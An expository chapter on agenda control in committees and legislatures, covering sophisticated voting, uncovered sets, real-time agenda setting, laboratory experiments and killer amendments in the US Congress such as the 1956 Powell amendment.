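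Bhattacharya and Ciardiello (2026), in *On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations*, prove that a group like this can reach the stable policy from any starting policy through a series of sincere majority votes. In the example, this takes two votes. The policy (2, 2) beats (3, 1) by three to one, and (3, 3) then beats (2, 2) by the same margin.

Their proof also uses mirrors, but here they move policy inward. The voters form pairs on opposite sides of the stable policy. A proposal that moves policy straight towards the line through one pair pleases both members of that pair and normally one member of every other pair, which is just enough for a majority. The setter can repeat this with different pairs to lead the group around the stable policy until she finds a point that loses to it.

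This mirrors McKelvey's result but favours the voters, because once the group has adopted the stable policy, no later proposal can win a majority against it. But the theorem only proves that a suitable series of votes exists. Somebody still has to propose the right policies, and a chair who dislikes the stable one can leave it off the agenda.

Such groups are also rare. Bhattacharya and Ciardiello assume that the stable policy is not any voter's favourite. Saari's results imply that, with two issues, such a policy survives small changes in preferences only in a committee of four. With six members, three lines would have to cross at exactly the same point, and a small change in one member's preferences could separate them.

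## Can voters defend themselves by looking ahead?

A chair who plans the order of votes usually counts on members to vote for whatever they prefer at each step. In Levine and Plott's laboratory, the only agenda that failed did so after a straw vote showed members where the voting was heading. Members who look ahead can limit what a chair achieves with an agenda announced in advance, but they have much less protection against a chair who chooses each proposal after seeing the result of the previous vote.

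### Working back from the last vote

Suppose the tenants vote first between the playground (X) and the garden (Y), and the winner then meets the bicycle shed (Z). Sincere voters choose the playground and then the shed. Sophisticated voters start from the last vote and work back, a method game theorists call backward induction. They see that the shed would beat the playground in the last vote but lose to the garden. The first vote is therefore in effect a choice between the shed and the garden, and the garden wins by two votes to one.

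Only the first member has to change his vote. The playground is his favourite, but if he votes for it, the shed, which he likes least, wins. If he votes for the garden, his second choice, it wins.

The order still matters, as the same three members show under other agendas.

| Order on the agenda | Amendment procedure, sincere voters | Amendment procedure, sophisticated voters | Successive procedure, sophisticated voters |
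|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | Z | Y | X |
| Y, Z, X | X | Z | Y |
| Z, X, Y | Y | X | Z |

Under the amendment procedure, a chair who wants the playground should put it last if the members vote sincerely. If they look ahead, she should put the garden last, because the playground beats it. If she wrongly expects sincere voting and puts the playground last, the tenants get the shed.

When there is a Condorcet winner, voters who look ahead can make sure it wins. In the rent example, the chair defeated the small cut by putting it first under the successive procedure. But if the second member looks ahead, he sees that the large cut will win if the small one fails, so he votes for the small cut and it passes. The same reasoning works for any series of two-way votes, because a majority will always choose the branch that leads to the Condorcet winner.

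Anesi and Yu (2025), in *No Way Out*, argue that this protection has a drawback. They study a committee that chooses a policy repeatedly and learns from the results. If there is always a Condorcet winner, no chair can change the choices by changing the agenda. But in that case, an interest group that pushes its favourite policy through once can be sure that doing so won't make the committee choose it less often overall. Where the agenda can change the outcome, the same push might backfire, because trying a different policy changes what the committee learns and so what it chooses next.

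To look ahead, voters also need to know how the others will vote. The first tenant has to know that the shed would beat the playground and that the garden would beat the shed. If he wrongly thinks the playground would win the last vote, he will support it and get the shed. When members are unsure of each other's preferences, a Condorcet winner can lose even if nearly everyone on the committee likes it best, according to *Agendas, Strategic Voting, and Signaling with Incomplete Information*.

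### What a fixed agenda can reach

In the budget example, member A moved the committee from the existing budget, (3, 2), to his own favourite, (0, 0), by proposing (0.5, 3.5) first. This worked only because C voted sincerely.

If everyone looks ahead, A can reverse the order. He announces that the members will vote on (0, 0) first and then put (0.5, 3.5) against the winner. If (0, 0) fails, A and C will vote to replace the existing budget with (0.5, 3.5). If (0, 0) passes, A and B will keep it in the second vote. So B has to choose between (0, 0) and (0.5, 3.5), and the threat of (0.5, 3.5) makes him vote for (0, 0), although he likes the existing budget better than either.

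In *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions*, a 1981 conference paper that became an article in 1984, Shepsle and Weingast studied what such agendas can do when everyone acts strategically. Their result relies on the idea of covering. Policy A covers policy B if A beats B and every policy that beats A also beats B. The uncovered set contains the policies that no other policy covers. Each of them either beats any other given policy directly or beats a third policy that does.

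Shepsle and Weingast proved that a chair with a fixed agenda under the amendment procedure can lead sophisticated voters to a policy if and only if the status quo doesn't cover it, meaning that the policy beats the status quo or beats another policy that does. A's budget, (0, 0), meets this condition because it beats (0.5, 3.5), which beats the status quo, (3, 2).

The limit is two steps because the alternative the chair uses as a threat stays on the agenda. A majority will accept a policy it likes less than the status quo only if refusing leads to something it likes even less. The threat must therefore be able to defeat the status quo, or members would reject the chair's policy, knowing the status quo would survive. But on a fixed agenda the threat also comes up for a vote if the chair's policy passes, so her policy must be able to defeat the threat.

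In the spatial model, two steps from a status quo at distance *d* from the centre of the yolk can lead to a point at most *d* + 4*r* from that centre, where *r* is the yolk's radius. Feld and colleagues note that if the centre is an available option, the limit falls to 4*r*, however extreme the status quo is. For the tenants, the heating cut that all three members disliked lies beyond *d* + 4*r*, so no fixed agenda of this kind could lead sophisticated members to it. A's favourite lies well inside the limit, so the limit does not stop A from obtaining it.

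Banks (1985), in *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control*, identified exactly which alternatives can win under the amendment procedure when voters look ahead. These may be only part of the uncovered set, so even the uncovered set can overstate what a chair can achieve.

McKelvey's earlier theorem had suggested that majority rule could lead to any outcome, but he was more hopeful in *Covering, dominance, and institution-free properties of social change* (1986). He showed that the uncovered set contains the outcomes of two-candidate competition in a large electorate, cooperation in a small committee, and sophisticated voting in a legislature. He concluded that the choice of institution might make little difference to the outcome.

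### Agendas that remove the threat

Ordeshook and Schwartz objected in *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (1987) that this literature considered only agendas of the amendment type. Agendas in committees and legislatures, notably the US Congress, often take other forms. When Ordeshook and Schwartz allowed every type of agenda found in common parliamentary practice, they found that the agenda setter had more influence, even over voters who looked ahead.

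The successive procedure shows how much the form can matter. Suppose the tenants' chair announces that three budgets will each get a yes-or-no vote and that the first to pass will be final. The heating cut, (5, −5.5), comes first, then (5, 6), then (0.5, 3.5). If all three fail, the existing budget stays.

Reasoning backward from the last vote, the members can see that A and C would pass (0.5, 3.5) over the existing budget. B and C prefer (5, 6) to (0.5, 3.5), so they would pass (5, 6) in the second vote. The real alternative to the heating cut in the first vote is therefore (5, 6). A and B prefer the heating cut, so it passes at once. Although the members looked ahead correctly, they adopted a budget that each of them likes less than the existing one.

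If the chair used the same list under the amendment procedure, the tenants would end up with (5, 6). The heating cut would still have to go to a vote against (0.5, 3.5), which beats it. Under the successive procedure that vote never happens, because voting stops as soon as something passes. With a fixed agenda of this type, a chair can reach any outcome that a chain of majority votes connects to the status quo, however long the chain.

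### A chair who chooses as she goes

In both cases the chair has to publish the whole agenda and stick to it. Under real-time agenda control she can change her mind, so she can't credibly threaten to propose something that she wouldn't want to propose when the time came. Voters can't see her later proposals, but they may be able to predict them if they know what she wants.

*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models this case. In each round, the chair makes one proposal, and the members vote between it and the current policy. The winner becomes the current policy for the next round. Everyone knows how many rounds there will be and what everyone else wants, and nobody can make binding promises.

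Their main example has four policies. The chair, who has no vote, ranks them *w*, *x*, *y*, *z*, and the status quo is *z*, her least favourite. Three voters can have these rankings:

| Voter | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | *z* | *w* | *x* | *y* |
| Second | *x* | *y* | *z* | *w* |
| Third | *y* | *z* | *w* | *x* |

All three voters prefer the status quo, *z*, to the chair's favourite, *w*. The status quo also covers *w*, because the only policy that beats *z* is *y*, which beats *w* as well. With a fixed agenda under the amendment procedure, the chair could therefore do no better than *x*. She would get it by listing *x* first and *y* second.

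With three rounds in real time, she gets *w*. In each round she proposes the policy she likes best among those that a majority prefers to the current one, so she moves from *z* to *y* to *x* to *w*.

We can see why voters who look ahead let this happen by starting with the last round. In that round, she will replace the current policy with *w* if it is *x*, with *x* if it is *y*, and with *y* if it is *z*. Knowing this, the voters can work out where each earlier vote leads.

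| Round | Proposal and current policy | Final result if it passes | Final result if it fails | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *y* against *z* | *w* | *x* | First and third |
| 2 | *x* against *y* | *w* | *x* | First and third |
| 3 | *w* against *x* | *w* | *x* | First and third |

In every round, the voters are in effect choosing between *w* and *x*, and the same two prefer *w*. In the first round, the first voter votes for the policy she likes least over *z*, her favourite. Voting for *z* wouldn't save it, because the chair would still have two rounds in which to reach *x*. In the second round, the third voter votes for his least favourite policy over his favourite for the same reason.

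The chair could skip the intermediate steps and propose *w* in the first round. The first and third voters would accept it, since refusing would lead to *x*. All three voters would then end up with *w* in place of a policy they all preferred to it.

The voters could keep *z* if they all agreed to reject every proposal and kept to the agreement. But in the last round the second and third voters would be tempted to accept *y*, which both prefer to *z*. Ali and colleagues leave open how far voting blocs could resist a chair who plays members off against each other.

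### When does the chair get everything?

The result depends on a condition that Ali and colleagues call manipulability. For every policy except the chair's favourite, there must be another that both she and a majority prefer. If the condition holds, a chair with enough rounds gets her favourite from any starting point. With a finite list of policies and no ties in anyone's ranking, she needs at most one round fewer than there are policies. With a continuous range of policies, she can get as close to her favourite as she likes. If the condition fails, there is at least one starting point from which she can't get her favourite, however many rounds she has.

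The condition fails if there is a Condorcet winner other than the chair's favourite, because no majority will vote to replace it. With a single issue, if a policy lies between the chair's favourite and the middle voter's favourite, no majority will replace it with one the chair prefers.

With two issues, the outcome depends on which budget the chair wants. Suppose a building manager without a vote runs the tenants' budget meeting and wants (3, −10), a heating cut of 10,000 euros. From (3, 2) she can get A and B to accept a budget just short of (3, −2), which is very slightly better for both of them. She can't get any further, because all three members oppose a deeper cut, and combining it with a change to the garden budget would win over at most one of them.

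The manager would do better here if she could commit to a fixed agenda. She could announce a vote on (0.6, −3.4), followed by one on (0.5, 3.5), and A and B would accept the first budget to avoid the second. If she instead chose each proposal as voting went on, they wouldn't both believe that she would propose the second budget, because she doesn't want to raise spending on heating. B would reject (0.6, −3.4) and wait for (3, −2). Ali and colleagues find that when manipulability fails, either a fixed agenda or real-time control can be the more powerful, so fixing the agenda in advance doesn't always weaken the chair.

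With three or more issues, manipulability almost always holds when people judge policies by their distance from their favourites. Any policy other than the chair's favourite lies on a plane at right angles to the direction of her favourite. A short step within that plane leaves her almost as well off. The policy is stable within the plane only if the members' favourites are arranged around it with the kind of symmetry that Plott described. Such symmetry almost never occurs, so a majority will prefer some short step. The chair can then add a small move towards her favourite and keep that majority.

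With two issues, this plane becomes a line, and some policy on a line always suits the middle voter, which is why the manager got stuck. She can get unstuck by adding a third issue, such as the cleaning budget, even if it is already exactly what she wants. She can then offer small changes on one issue to win votes on another, and with enough rounds she gets very close to her favourite policy on all three.

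If the chair can hand out money, the same thing happens faster. Suppose each of three tenants is due 30 euros from a common fund. The manager proposes to pay them (30.01, 30.01, 0), then (30.02, 0, 0.01), and finally (0, 0.01, 0.02), and keeps the rest. If the tenants look ahead, the second and third compare the last two divisions at every vote. Each gains a cent by voting yes, and the manager ends up with 89.97 of the 90 euros. Ali and colleagues prove that three rounds are enough in problems of this kind under any rule that requires no more than a two-thirds majority. Under stricter rules the manager needs more rounds, but the members are protected only if at least one member has a veto.

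Without such payments, "enough rounds" may be a very large number. Ali and colleagues stress that the chair gets her way even if the voters nearly agree and she is far from them all. But each of her successful proposals must still beat the previous one in a majority vote, so the yolk limits how far she can move the outcome in each round. If the tenants' yolk had a radius of 0.1 and everything else stayed the same, the manager would need at least 57 rounds to reach a budget as far from the centre as her favourite. The theorem is more worrying for a sharply divided committee, or one whose chair can trade favours, than for a large group that mostly agrees.

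### Why a deadline helps the chair

The chair also needs everyone to know in advance when the voting will end. Ali and colleagues compare their model with one in which voting stops only when she proposes no change or a proposal fails. Under that rule, she gets only *y*, her third choice, in the four-policy example.

The proposer can no longer credibly promise to stop at *x*. If the committee adopted *x*, she would then propose *w*, and it would pass. When the current policy is *y*, the voters therefore treat a move to *x* as a move to *w*. The second and third voters prefer *y* to *w*, so they refuse. Starting from *z*, the committee moves to *y* and goes no further. In the last round before a deadline, by contrast, she can offer *x* and the voters know she will have no chance to change it.

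A chair generally does best with several rounds and a deadline, and an open-ended process is never better for her than a single round. Ali and colleagues suggest that a chair might therefore invent a deadline by creating a sense of crisis, or by tying her issue to one with a real time limit, such as raising a government's debt ceiling. Voters don't need to know the deadline from the start. When the group is dividing money under simple majority rule, it is enough for them to learn it three rounds before the end.

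Letting more people make proposals may not solve the problem. *Democratic Policy Making with Real-Time Agenda Setting*, by Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo, models a group whose members take turns proposing a policy, with each successful proposal replacing the one before. When the group is distributing benefits and enough members have had a turn, the last proposer is effectively a dictator, with as much power as someone who controls the whole agenda.

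These models assume that the chair knows what the voters want. *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters* (Evdokimov 2024) considers a chair who makes offers until the voters accept one, when each voter has some private information about which policy is best. When all the voters' information is equally precise, and as it becomes almost perfect, a patient chair can do as well as if she knew everything they know. When one voter is much better informed than the rest, the chair's power depends on how much the voters' interests differ. Evdokimov also finds that requiring more votes for approval can help the chair.

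### Do people look ahead?

Catherine Eckel and Charles Holt tested whether voters look ahead in a laboratory study, *Strategic Voting in Agenda-Controlled Committee Experiments* (1989). They gave committees a fixed agenda of two-way votes and paid participants according to the result. At first people voted sincerely, but they looked ahead more often as they gained experience. Holding several meetings with the same preferences encouraged this more than telling everyone how many voters had each set of preferences.

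This suggests that a standing committee that often meets about similar questions will learn to defend itself, while a group that meets once probably won't. It also fits the table of courtyard votes, where the chair's best order depended on how the members voted. Eckel and Holt point out that an agenda setter can control the result if she knows how the members will vote.

The order can matter for a different reason when a committee votes on several proposals, each of which can pass or fail. Fischbacher and Schudy, in *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions* (2020), put 225 people into committees of three with three proposals. Each proposal gave one member six points and took two points from each of the other two. If all three passed, each member gained two points.

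Selfish members who reason backwards from the last vote would pass none of the three proposals. The third would fail because two members lose from it and nobody could repay them in a later vote. Since members could expect no favours in the third vote, they would have no reason to do any in the second, or in the first.

Participants often voted for proposals that lost them points, especially early ones. A chair chose the order in some sessions, and a computer chose it at random in others. Some groups saw how each member voted, while others learned only the result.

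| Position of the proposal | Secret votes, random order | Secret votes, chair's order | Open votes, random order | Open votes, chair's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 35% | 45% | 67% | 75% |
| Second | 22% | 32% | 40% | 51% |
| Third | 10% | 20% | 15% | 28% |

The percentages show how often members supported a proposal that lost them points. Members who had already got what they wanted had less reason to help others, so going first was an advantage. Chairs put their own proposal first 61 per cent of the time, and did so more often as the experiment went on. Some members who lost out because of the order punished the chair by voting against her proposal, mostly when votes were secret, but too few did so to deter her.

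When votes were secret, chairs also returned favours more reliably than other members. Chairs whose own proposal came first and passed supported the third proposal 48 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for other members in the same position. The chairs used their power, but it would be harsh to say they simply exploited the others. Strict backward reasoning would have removed both the chairs' advantage and everyone's gains from cooperation.

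Casella's *Storable Votes and Agenda Order Control* reports an experiment in which members voted on a series of proposals and could each use one bonus vote on the proposal they cared about most. In theory, the chair could gain by using the order to signal his own priorities. But participants had trouble spotting such strategies, and they earned practically the same whether the chair chose the order or it was set from outside. Unlike Fischbacher and Schudy's participants, they didn't know each other's preferences, which left little room for trading favours.

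Dougherty, Kisaalita and colleagues (2018), in *Stopping rules for majority voting*, compared ways of ending the voting. They had 245 students choose points on a map in groups of five. A computer picked a member at random to make each proposal. In some groups a majority decided when to stop, in others the voting ended after 15 minutes, and in the rest a chair decided. If members reason backward from the deadline, the first proposer in a timed group should wait until the last moment and then propose their own favourite. But the timed groups' results differed little from those of groups that voted to stop, which suggests that few people reasoned this way.

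When the chair could choose to end the voting, the results were better for her and voting could last more than three times as many rounds. But the chairs who kept their groups voting longest did not get results closer to their favourites. Because randomly chosen members made the proposals, the experiment doesn't test what happens when a single chair makes every proposal before a known deadline.

In the four-policy example, such a chair can make the same proposals whether her voters all look ahead or all vote sincerely. A mixed group could cause her more trouble. If the second voter looks ahead and the other two vote sincerely, a chair who keeps the same strategy ends up with *x*. Ali and colleagues suspect that her power over partly sophisticated voters depends on how they reason and on how much they differ from one another.

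## What is a killer amendment, and how often does one succeed?

A killer amendment is an amendment whose adoption causes the defeat of a bill that would otherwise have passed. In many legislatures any member can propose an amendment, and the chamber votes on it before it votes on the bill, so members as well as the chair can use the order of votes to change a result. A member who lacks the votes to defeat a bill may be able to amend it into one that will fail.

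The US Congress votes on the status quo last, which gives opponents of a bill a chance to defeat it with a killer amendment. If the amended bill loses that final vote, members can't go back and vote on the original.

### Three conditions and a cycle

Finocchiaro and Jenkins, in *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress*, a 2006 working paper, give three conditions for a killer amendment:

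1. A majority prefers the bill to the status quo.
2. A majority prefers the amended bill to the bill.
3. A majority prefers the status quo to the amended bill.

If the first condition fails, the bill would have failed even without the amendment. If the second fails, the amendment loses. If the third fails, the amended bill passes, so the amendment changes the bill without killing it. When all three hold, the majority preferences form a cycle, like the tenants' cycle over the courtyard.

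Their example has three legislators, whom we can call the moderate, the reformer and the opponent.

| Legislator | First choice | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Bill | Status quo | Amended bill |
| Reformer | Amended bill | Bill | Status quo |
| Opponent | Status quo | Amended bill | Bill |

If everyone votes sincerely, the reformer and the opponent adopt the amendment. In the final vote the moderate joins the opponent, and the amended bill fails. The opponent gets his first choice, although the other two legislators preferred the original bill to no bill.

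The reformer helped him defeat the bill, and she ends up with the result she likes least. If she looks ahead, she sees that the amended bill will lose, so the vote on the amendment is in effect a choice between the bill and the status quo. She then joins the moderate in voting against the amendment, even though she likes it, and the bill passes by two votes to one. Only one member has to cast a sophisticated vote for the attempt to fail.

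A killer amendment can also work when the opponent ranks the amended bill last. The original bill is then the Condorcet winner, because he and the moderate both prefer it to the amended version. If he votes for the amendment anyway, it still passes with the reformer's sincere vote, and the amended bill still fails. This strategy depends on the opponent's insincere vote and doesn't require a cycle. Finocchiaro and Jenkins leave such cases out of their search, partly because the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal had found little evidence that they were common.

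With sincere voters, a killer amendment also needs more than one issue. On a single issue, as in the rent example, the middle member is on the winning side of every vote. If she prefers the bill to the status quo, and the status quo to the amended bill, she must prefer the bill to the amended bill, so the amendment fails. Opponents therefore have to find a second issue that splits the bill's supporters. The political scientist William Riker, who documented several of the best-known cases, called this kind of strategy "heresthetics".

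### Amendments that only look like killers

Many amendments make a bill more or less ambitious without raising a new issue. In Finocchiaro and Jenkins's terms, a weakening amendment increases the number of members who support the bill, and a strengthening amendment reduces that number. A bill may still have a majority after a strengthening amendment.

A saving amendment, the opposite of a killer amendment, rescues a bill that would otherwise fail. Suppose the moderate would reject the reformer's bill as it stands but accept a milder version. The reformer should then vote for an amendment that makes the bill milder, even though she prefers the original, because otherwise no bill will pass. Protecting a bill from a killer amendment can require the same kind of sophisticated vote.

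Other amendments are mostly symbolic. In the 1979–80 Congress, the House voted 408 to 1 to amend a bill on the public debt limit, then defeated the bill 215 to 200. The amendment changed a date and lowered the debt ceiling by a few per cent. If members voted sincerely, it can't have caused the defeat. Anyone who prefers the amended bill to the original, and the original to the status quo, must also prefer the amended bill to the status quo. An amendment can therefore turn only members who dislike it against the bill, and just one member had voted against this amendment.

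The same reasoning gives a rough test for any alleged killer amendment. It can't have driven away more of the bill's supporters than the number of members who opposed it, so an amendment that passed almost unanimously is unlikely to have killed the bill.

### Why the reformer might vote for it anyway

If one sophisticated vote can stop a killer amendment, it is puzzling that any succeed. One possible reason is that the reformer doesn't know how the others will vote. Finocchiaro and Jenkins doubt that this matters much in Congress, where party leaders and senior colleagues can tell her what an amendment is likely to do. They cite James Enelow, who analysed saving and killer amendments in 1981 and expected members to mostly agree on which was which.

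In their 1985 article "Farquharson and Fenno", Arthur Denzau, Riker and Kenneth Shepsle put more weight on the voters at home. The title refers to the theorist of sophisticated voting and to Richard Fenno, who studied how members of Congress deal with their constituents. If the reformer's constituents want the amendment, she has to explain that she voted against it to save the bill. To do that she has to explain parliamentary procedure, while a rival candidate can criticize her vote without mentioning the procedure.

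The size of the chamber adds to the problem. In the three-person example, the reformer knows that her vote decides the result. In a House of more than 400 members, her vote will probably make no difference to the bill, but it will appear on her record. She may reasonably vote for the amendment and hope that enough colleagues vote against it, but if many members reason this way, the amendment passes.

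Jenkins and Munger (2003), in *Investigating the Incidence of Killer Amendments in Congress*, examined when these pressures are strong enough for an attempt to succeed. According to Finocchiaro and Jenkins's summary of their criteria, a likely killer amendment divides both parties internally and concerns something constituents care about and can understand at once. A member of the majority party often proposes it. An obscure change to a funding formula would not meet these criteria, because a member could vote against it without constituents noticing.

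Jenkins and Munger added two cases from Reconstruction, the period after the American Civil War: an amendment to a bill to fund the College of William and Mary, and an amendment by Charles Sumner. Scholars had already proposed three others: the Wilmot Proviso, which would have banned slavery in land taken from Mexico; the DePew amendment to a plan for electing senators directly; and the Powell amendment of 1956. All five concerned race. This fits the theory, since few subjects made a strategic vote harder to explain, but five cases that scholars happened to notice are not a representative sample.

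### The Powell amendment

In 1954 the Supreme Court ruled in *Brown v. Board of Education* that segregation in public schools was unconstitutional. Two years later, the House of Representatives considered a bill to help states pay for new school buildings. Adam Clayton Powell, a Democrat from New York, proposed an amendment to deny the money to any state that failed to comply with the Court's decisions.

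President Eisenhower's plan for federal help with school buildings "seemed destined for quick enactment" when it reached Congress earlier that year, according to The Harvard Crimson's *The Powell Amendment*. The bill that reached the House floor differed from his plan, and members voted on both on 5 July 1956. The Powell amendment passed by 225 to 192 (Voteview, *84th Congress > House > Vote 122*). The table lists this vote in order with the day's other recorded votes on the bill, using data from Voteview and from Finocchiaro and Jenkins.

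| Question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Share out the money according to the federal taxes collected in each state | 168 | 250 |
| Adopt the Powell amendment | 225 | 192 |
| Send the bill back and substitute the administration's plan | 158 | 262 |
| Pass the amended bill | 194 | 224 |

The desegregation amendment to the school aid bill would have failed if 17 of its supporters had voted against it. The House would have passed the amended bill if 16 of the members who voted against it had supported it.

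In Riker's account, a majority of the House wanted school aid, and the amendment prevented them from getting it. Northern Democrats who wanted both aid and desegregation were in the reformer's position. Southern Democrats, who wanted aid without desegregation, were in the moderate's position. The opponents were the members who were against any federal aid.

Mackie (2003), in *Assuming irrational actors*, a chapter of *Democracy Defended*, points out that Riker told this story in two versions. In the first, either the House had a natural cycle or the opponents of aid had voted strategically for an amendment they didn't want. These two possibilities correspond to the two kinds of opponent in the three-legislator example. In the second version, Riker dropped the claim of a natural cycle and revised his estimates of how many members held each view. He also explained that members who wanted both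 aid and desegregation had not protected the bill because their constituents would not have let them vote against desegregation.

The word "killer" describes an amendment's effect, whatever its sponsor intended. Powell may simply have wanted to desegregate schools. Some of his supporters may also have preferred having no federal funding to funding segregated schools. For them, voting for the amendment would not have been a mistake, even if they knew it would defeat the bill. They would also have voted for the status quo over the original bill, so it is less certain that the original bill had a majority.

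### Would the school bill have passed without it?

Riker's critics have questioned whether most southern Democrats supported the bill before Powell amended it. According to Finocchiaro and Jenkins, Keith Krehbiel and Douglas Rivers in 1990, John Gilmour in 2001 and Mackie in 2003 all raised this doubt, using different methods. If most southern Democrats would have voted against federal aid anyway, the first condition fails, because the bill would have lost even without the amendment. Gilmour called his article an obituary for the Powell amendment voting cycle.

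The votes of 5 July can't settle whether the amendment killed the bill. A majority adopted the amendment and a majority then rejected the amended bill, but the House never voted on whether to pass the original. This is a general problem with killer amendments, which work because the original bill drops out when it loses to the amended version, so members never vote on it against the status quo. The William and Mary bill is a rare exception, because members voted on it in its original form two months after the amendment had killed it.

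Critics and defenders of Riker have therefore had to look for other evidence, such as the House's votes on another school construction bill the following year. Members defeated an anti-segregation amendment, but the bill died anyway when the House struck out its enacting clause, the opening words that give a bill legal force. The chronology in the Clarence Mitchell Papers' *1957-1960 Congressional Action on Civil Rights Legislation* lists both events.

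Mackie argues that these votes refute Riker's second version. The same legislators voted strategically against desegregation in 1957, having failed to do so in 1956, so their constituents can't have made strategic voting impossible. This is a strong objection, but members who had watched the 1956 bill fail could have learned to look ahead, as Eckel and Holt's participants did with practice, and might also have had a better explanation to give their constituents.

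The 1957 bill raises doubts about the first condition too. Without a desegregation amendment, it should have kept its southern supporters, yet it failed. But it was a different bill in a different year, so its defeat doesn't prove that the House would have rejected the unamended 1956 bill.

The best evidence on Riker's side comes from whip counts, which are private polls that party leaders take before important votes. *Growing the Vote* (Evans 2011) describes how the leadership drew up a question and assistants called zone whips put it to the Democrats in their part of the country. They sorted the answers into "yes", "leaning yes", "undecided", "leaning no" and "no". According to *Archival Sources* (Evans 2012), the House Democrats' counts from 1955 to 1961 survive in the papers of Carl Albert, a party leader from Oklahoma.

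In a 2003 conference paper, Evans and three colleagues reported that when Democrats were asked about a straight vote on the school construction bill, enough southern Democrats answered "yes" or "leaning yes" for the bill to pass easily. The researchers concluded that the episode did involve a voting cycle and that the Powell amendment did kill the bill. Finocchiaro and Jenkins, who describe these findings, regard them as solid support for Riker.

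Evans gives several reasons to trust what members told the whips. Members dealt with the same leaders repeatedly and had a reputation to protect, the leaders knew their districts well, and the people involved relied on the answers to plan strategy. But a southern Democrat who expected Powell's amendment to pass could safely promise to support the unamended bill, since he would probably never have to keep the promise. The whips also seldom polled the other party, so any forecast of the whole House needs a separate estimate of the Republican vote.

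Even so, the counts are better evidence of how the missing vote would have gone than anything the critics have, because they record what members said in advance about the right question. They make it more likely than not that the amendment killed the bill. But the 1957 votes still contradict Riker's explanation of why its supporters let that happen.

In May 1960, four years after the first attempt, the House voted 218 to 181 to add a Powell amendment to another school construction bill, as Voteview's *86th Congress > House > Vote 136* shows. The amendment barred racial and religious discrimination in schools built with the money. The House did not vote the amended bill down this time, so the amendment was not a killer under the three conditions. Whether an amendment kills a bill depends on how many supporters it drives away, so the same amendment may defeat a bill in one Congress but not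 in another.

### Two systematic searches

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often the tactic works, because scholars rarely write about amendments that changed nothing. Wilkerson (1999), in *“Killer” Amendments in Congress*, examined 76 alleged killer amendments from the two Congresses between 1993 and 1996, and used archives to trace what happened to each bill.

He also looked for strategic votes using NOMINATE, Poole and Rosenthal's statistical method, which places each member on a map according to their votes on many issues. The map suggests how a member would vote on an amendment if they followed their usual preferences. A vote that differs from this could be strategic.

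Wilkerson couldn't attribute the defeat of any bill to one of the 76 amendments, and he found very few identifiable strategic votes. This would suggest a success rate below about 4 per cent if the 76 were a random sample of attempts, but they are not quite that. According to Finocchiaro and Jenkins, Wilkerson relied on members' own descriptions of an amendment as a "killer". Anyone who dislikes an amendment has a reason to call it one, so some of the 76 probably never threatened a bill.

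Strategic votes are rare, as are successful killer amendments. In theory, killer amendments fail because the bill's supporters look ahead and vote against amendments they like. If that were the main defence, such votes would be common. Wilkerson's results suggest that most of these bills did not need strategic votes to survive, perhaps because a majority preferred even the amended version to the status quo, or because the amendment had too little support to pass.

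The political scientists Finocchiaro and Jenkins started instead with bills that had failed. They searched every recorded House vote from 1953 to 2004 and found 134 measures that the House had defeated on final passage. For 26 of these, members had first adopted at least one amendment by a recorded vote. Only these 26 cases in the data could have involved a killer amendment, and Finocchiaro and Jenkins then narrowed them down in several steps.

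They first used NOMINATE scores to check whether the voting involved more than one issue. If an amended bill combines two issues, the final vote should divide members along two dimensions of the NOMINATE map. Six cases didn't fit this pattern and were dropped, which left 20.

They then compared how well the map predicted the two votes. If some members vote strategically on the amendment and everyone votes sincerely on the bill, the final vote should be easier to predict. In the Powell case, the map correctly predicted 79 per cent of members' votes on the amendment and 87 per cent on the bill. This test might miss some killer amendments, because an amendment has the best chance of succeeding when none of the bill's supporters vote strategically, and both votes could then be equally easy to predict.

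They also drew a line across the map for each vote, separating the members predicted to vote yes from those predicted to vote no. If the lines for the amendment and the bill are parallel, members divided the same way on both votes, which suggests that the amendment didn't bring in a new issue. The lines for the Powell amendment and the school bill differed by about 30 degrees. The lines for a 1990s forestry bill and an amendment against building roads were almost exactly parallel.

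After these tests, only the Powell amendment was a likely killer. Seven bills had possible killers, and 12 had only unlikely ones. Finocchiaro and Jenkins then read news reports and congressional debates about the seven possible cases. They found that a 1979 budget resolution failed largely because members were absent from a late-night vote and party discipline broke down, and that a 2004 bill on budget rules lacked the votes to pass even before the House took it up.

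They concluded that at most five of the 134 defeats in more than fifty years, or less than 4 per cent, were likely due to killer amendments.

### How convincing are the other cases?

The table compares the Powell amendment with three of the more promising new cases. The last column, calculated from the final vote, gives the smallest number of "no" votes that would have had to change to "yes" for the bill to pass, assuming the same members voted.

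| Year and bill | Amendment | Vote on the amendment | Final vote | Changes needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956, school construction | No money for states that defy the Supreme Court | 225–192 | 194–224 | 16 |
| 1974, sugar programme | Minimum hourly pay for field workers on piece rates | 233–151 | 175–209 | 18 |
| 1977, budget targets | More defence spending | 225–184 | 84–320 | 119 |
| 1983, Treasury and Postal Service funding | No health-benefit money for most abortions | 226–182 | 141–259 | 60 |

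The sugar bill is the most persuasive of the new cases. The chairman of the Agriculture Committee warned that the labour amendments were dangerous, and other members said that overloading the bill could kill it. Southern Democrats and conservative Republicans voted together against the amendments. When the amendments passed, many of the Republicans turned against the bill and joined northern liberals in defeating it. Changing just 18 votes would have saved it.

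In 1983, Republicans already opposed the funding bill, and the abortion amendment drove away liberal Democrats who would otherwise have voted for it. One member said afterwards that the bill would have passed with the votes of the "pro-choice people". Members had understood the danger beforehand and fought over whether to allow a vote on the amendment. The required change of 60 votes is large, but abortion was the sort of issue on which that many members might change their votes together.

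The 1977 case looks weaker. The budget resolution lost by 236 votes, so for it to pass without the amendment, at least 119 of the members who rejected it would have had to support it. Only 184 members had voted against the increase in defence spending. Finocchiaro and Jenkins themselves mention that Republicans were unlikely to support a Democratic budget in any case, and that several other amendments added to the deficit and lost it more votes. The defence amendment may have contributed to the defeat but not been enough to cause it on its own.

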